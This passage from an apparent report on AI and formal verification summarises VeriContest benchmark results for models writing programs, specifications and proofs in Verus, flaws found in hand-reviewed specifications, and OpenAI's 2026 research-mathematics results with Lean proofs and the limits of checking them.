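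In May, VeriContest also tested models on writing the specification. Xie and colleagues gave ten models one attempt at each of their 1,006 problems in Verus. They ran the checker in a mode that rejects programs that assume claims without proving them. For the proof column, they gave the model a correct program and specification.

| | Program only | Specification only | Proof only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
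| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.1% | 12.1% | 5.5% | 1.3% |

If GPT-5.5's successes on the three parts were independent, it would complete all three on about 7.7% of the problems, close to the 6.8% it achieved. A failed proof is weak evidence that the program is wrong, since nearly all of GPT-5.5's programs passed the tests. Feedback also improved its proofs. On a sample of 200 problems, its success rate rose from 10.5% at the first attempt to 48.5% within ten rounds of repair.

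Models wrote better programs from English descriptions than from formal specifications. GPT-5.5 solved 97.5% of the problems from the description alone, 77.4% from the specification alone and 84.5% from both. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen far fewer specifications than ordinary problem descriptions in training. One common error was copying terms that are valid only in the proof into the program.

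Experts find specifications difficult too. After reviewing those in VeriContest by hand, Xie and colleagues tested them with wrong answers, which a complete specification should reject. They found 60 that accepted some. In one problem, the program has to return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number isn't there. The specification didn't rule out other negative numbers, so a program that returned −9 and −8 as positions could have been proved to meet it.

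### Research mathematics with and without formal proofs

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level math problems. OpenAI noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing open problems, produced by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs and a 249-page manuscript. These proofs are far more advanced than the textbook algorithms that most models failed on in AlgoVeri, though the two tasks differ too much to compare directly.

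*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a statement that people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and that the model then formalized each one in Lean. OpenAI also released the model's narration of how it had thought about each problem. Lean can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but it can't confirm that the narration describes how the model found the proof. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript.

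In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, only some of which had formal proofs. When there is a formal proof, a reader can concentrate on the definitions and the statement of the theorem. Otherwise, someone has to follow the argument line by line. A model can help, but a single reading by a model isn't reliable enough, since even GPT-5.5 accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test.
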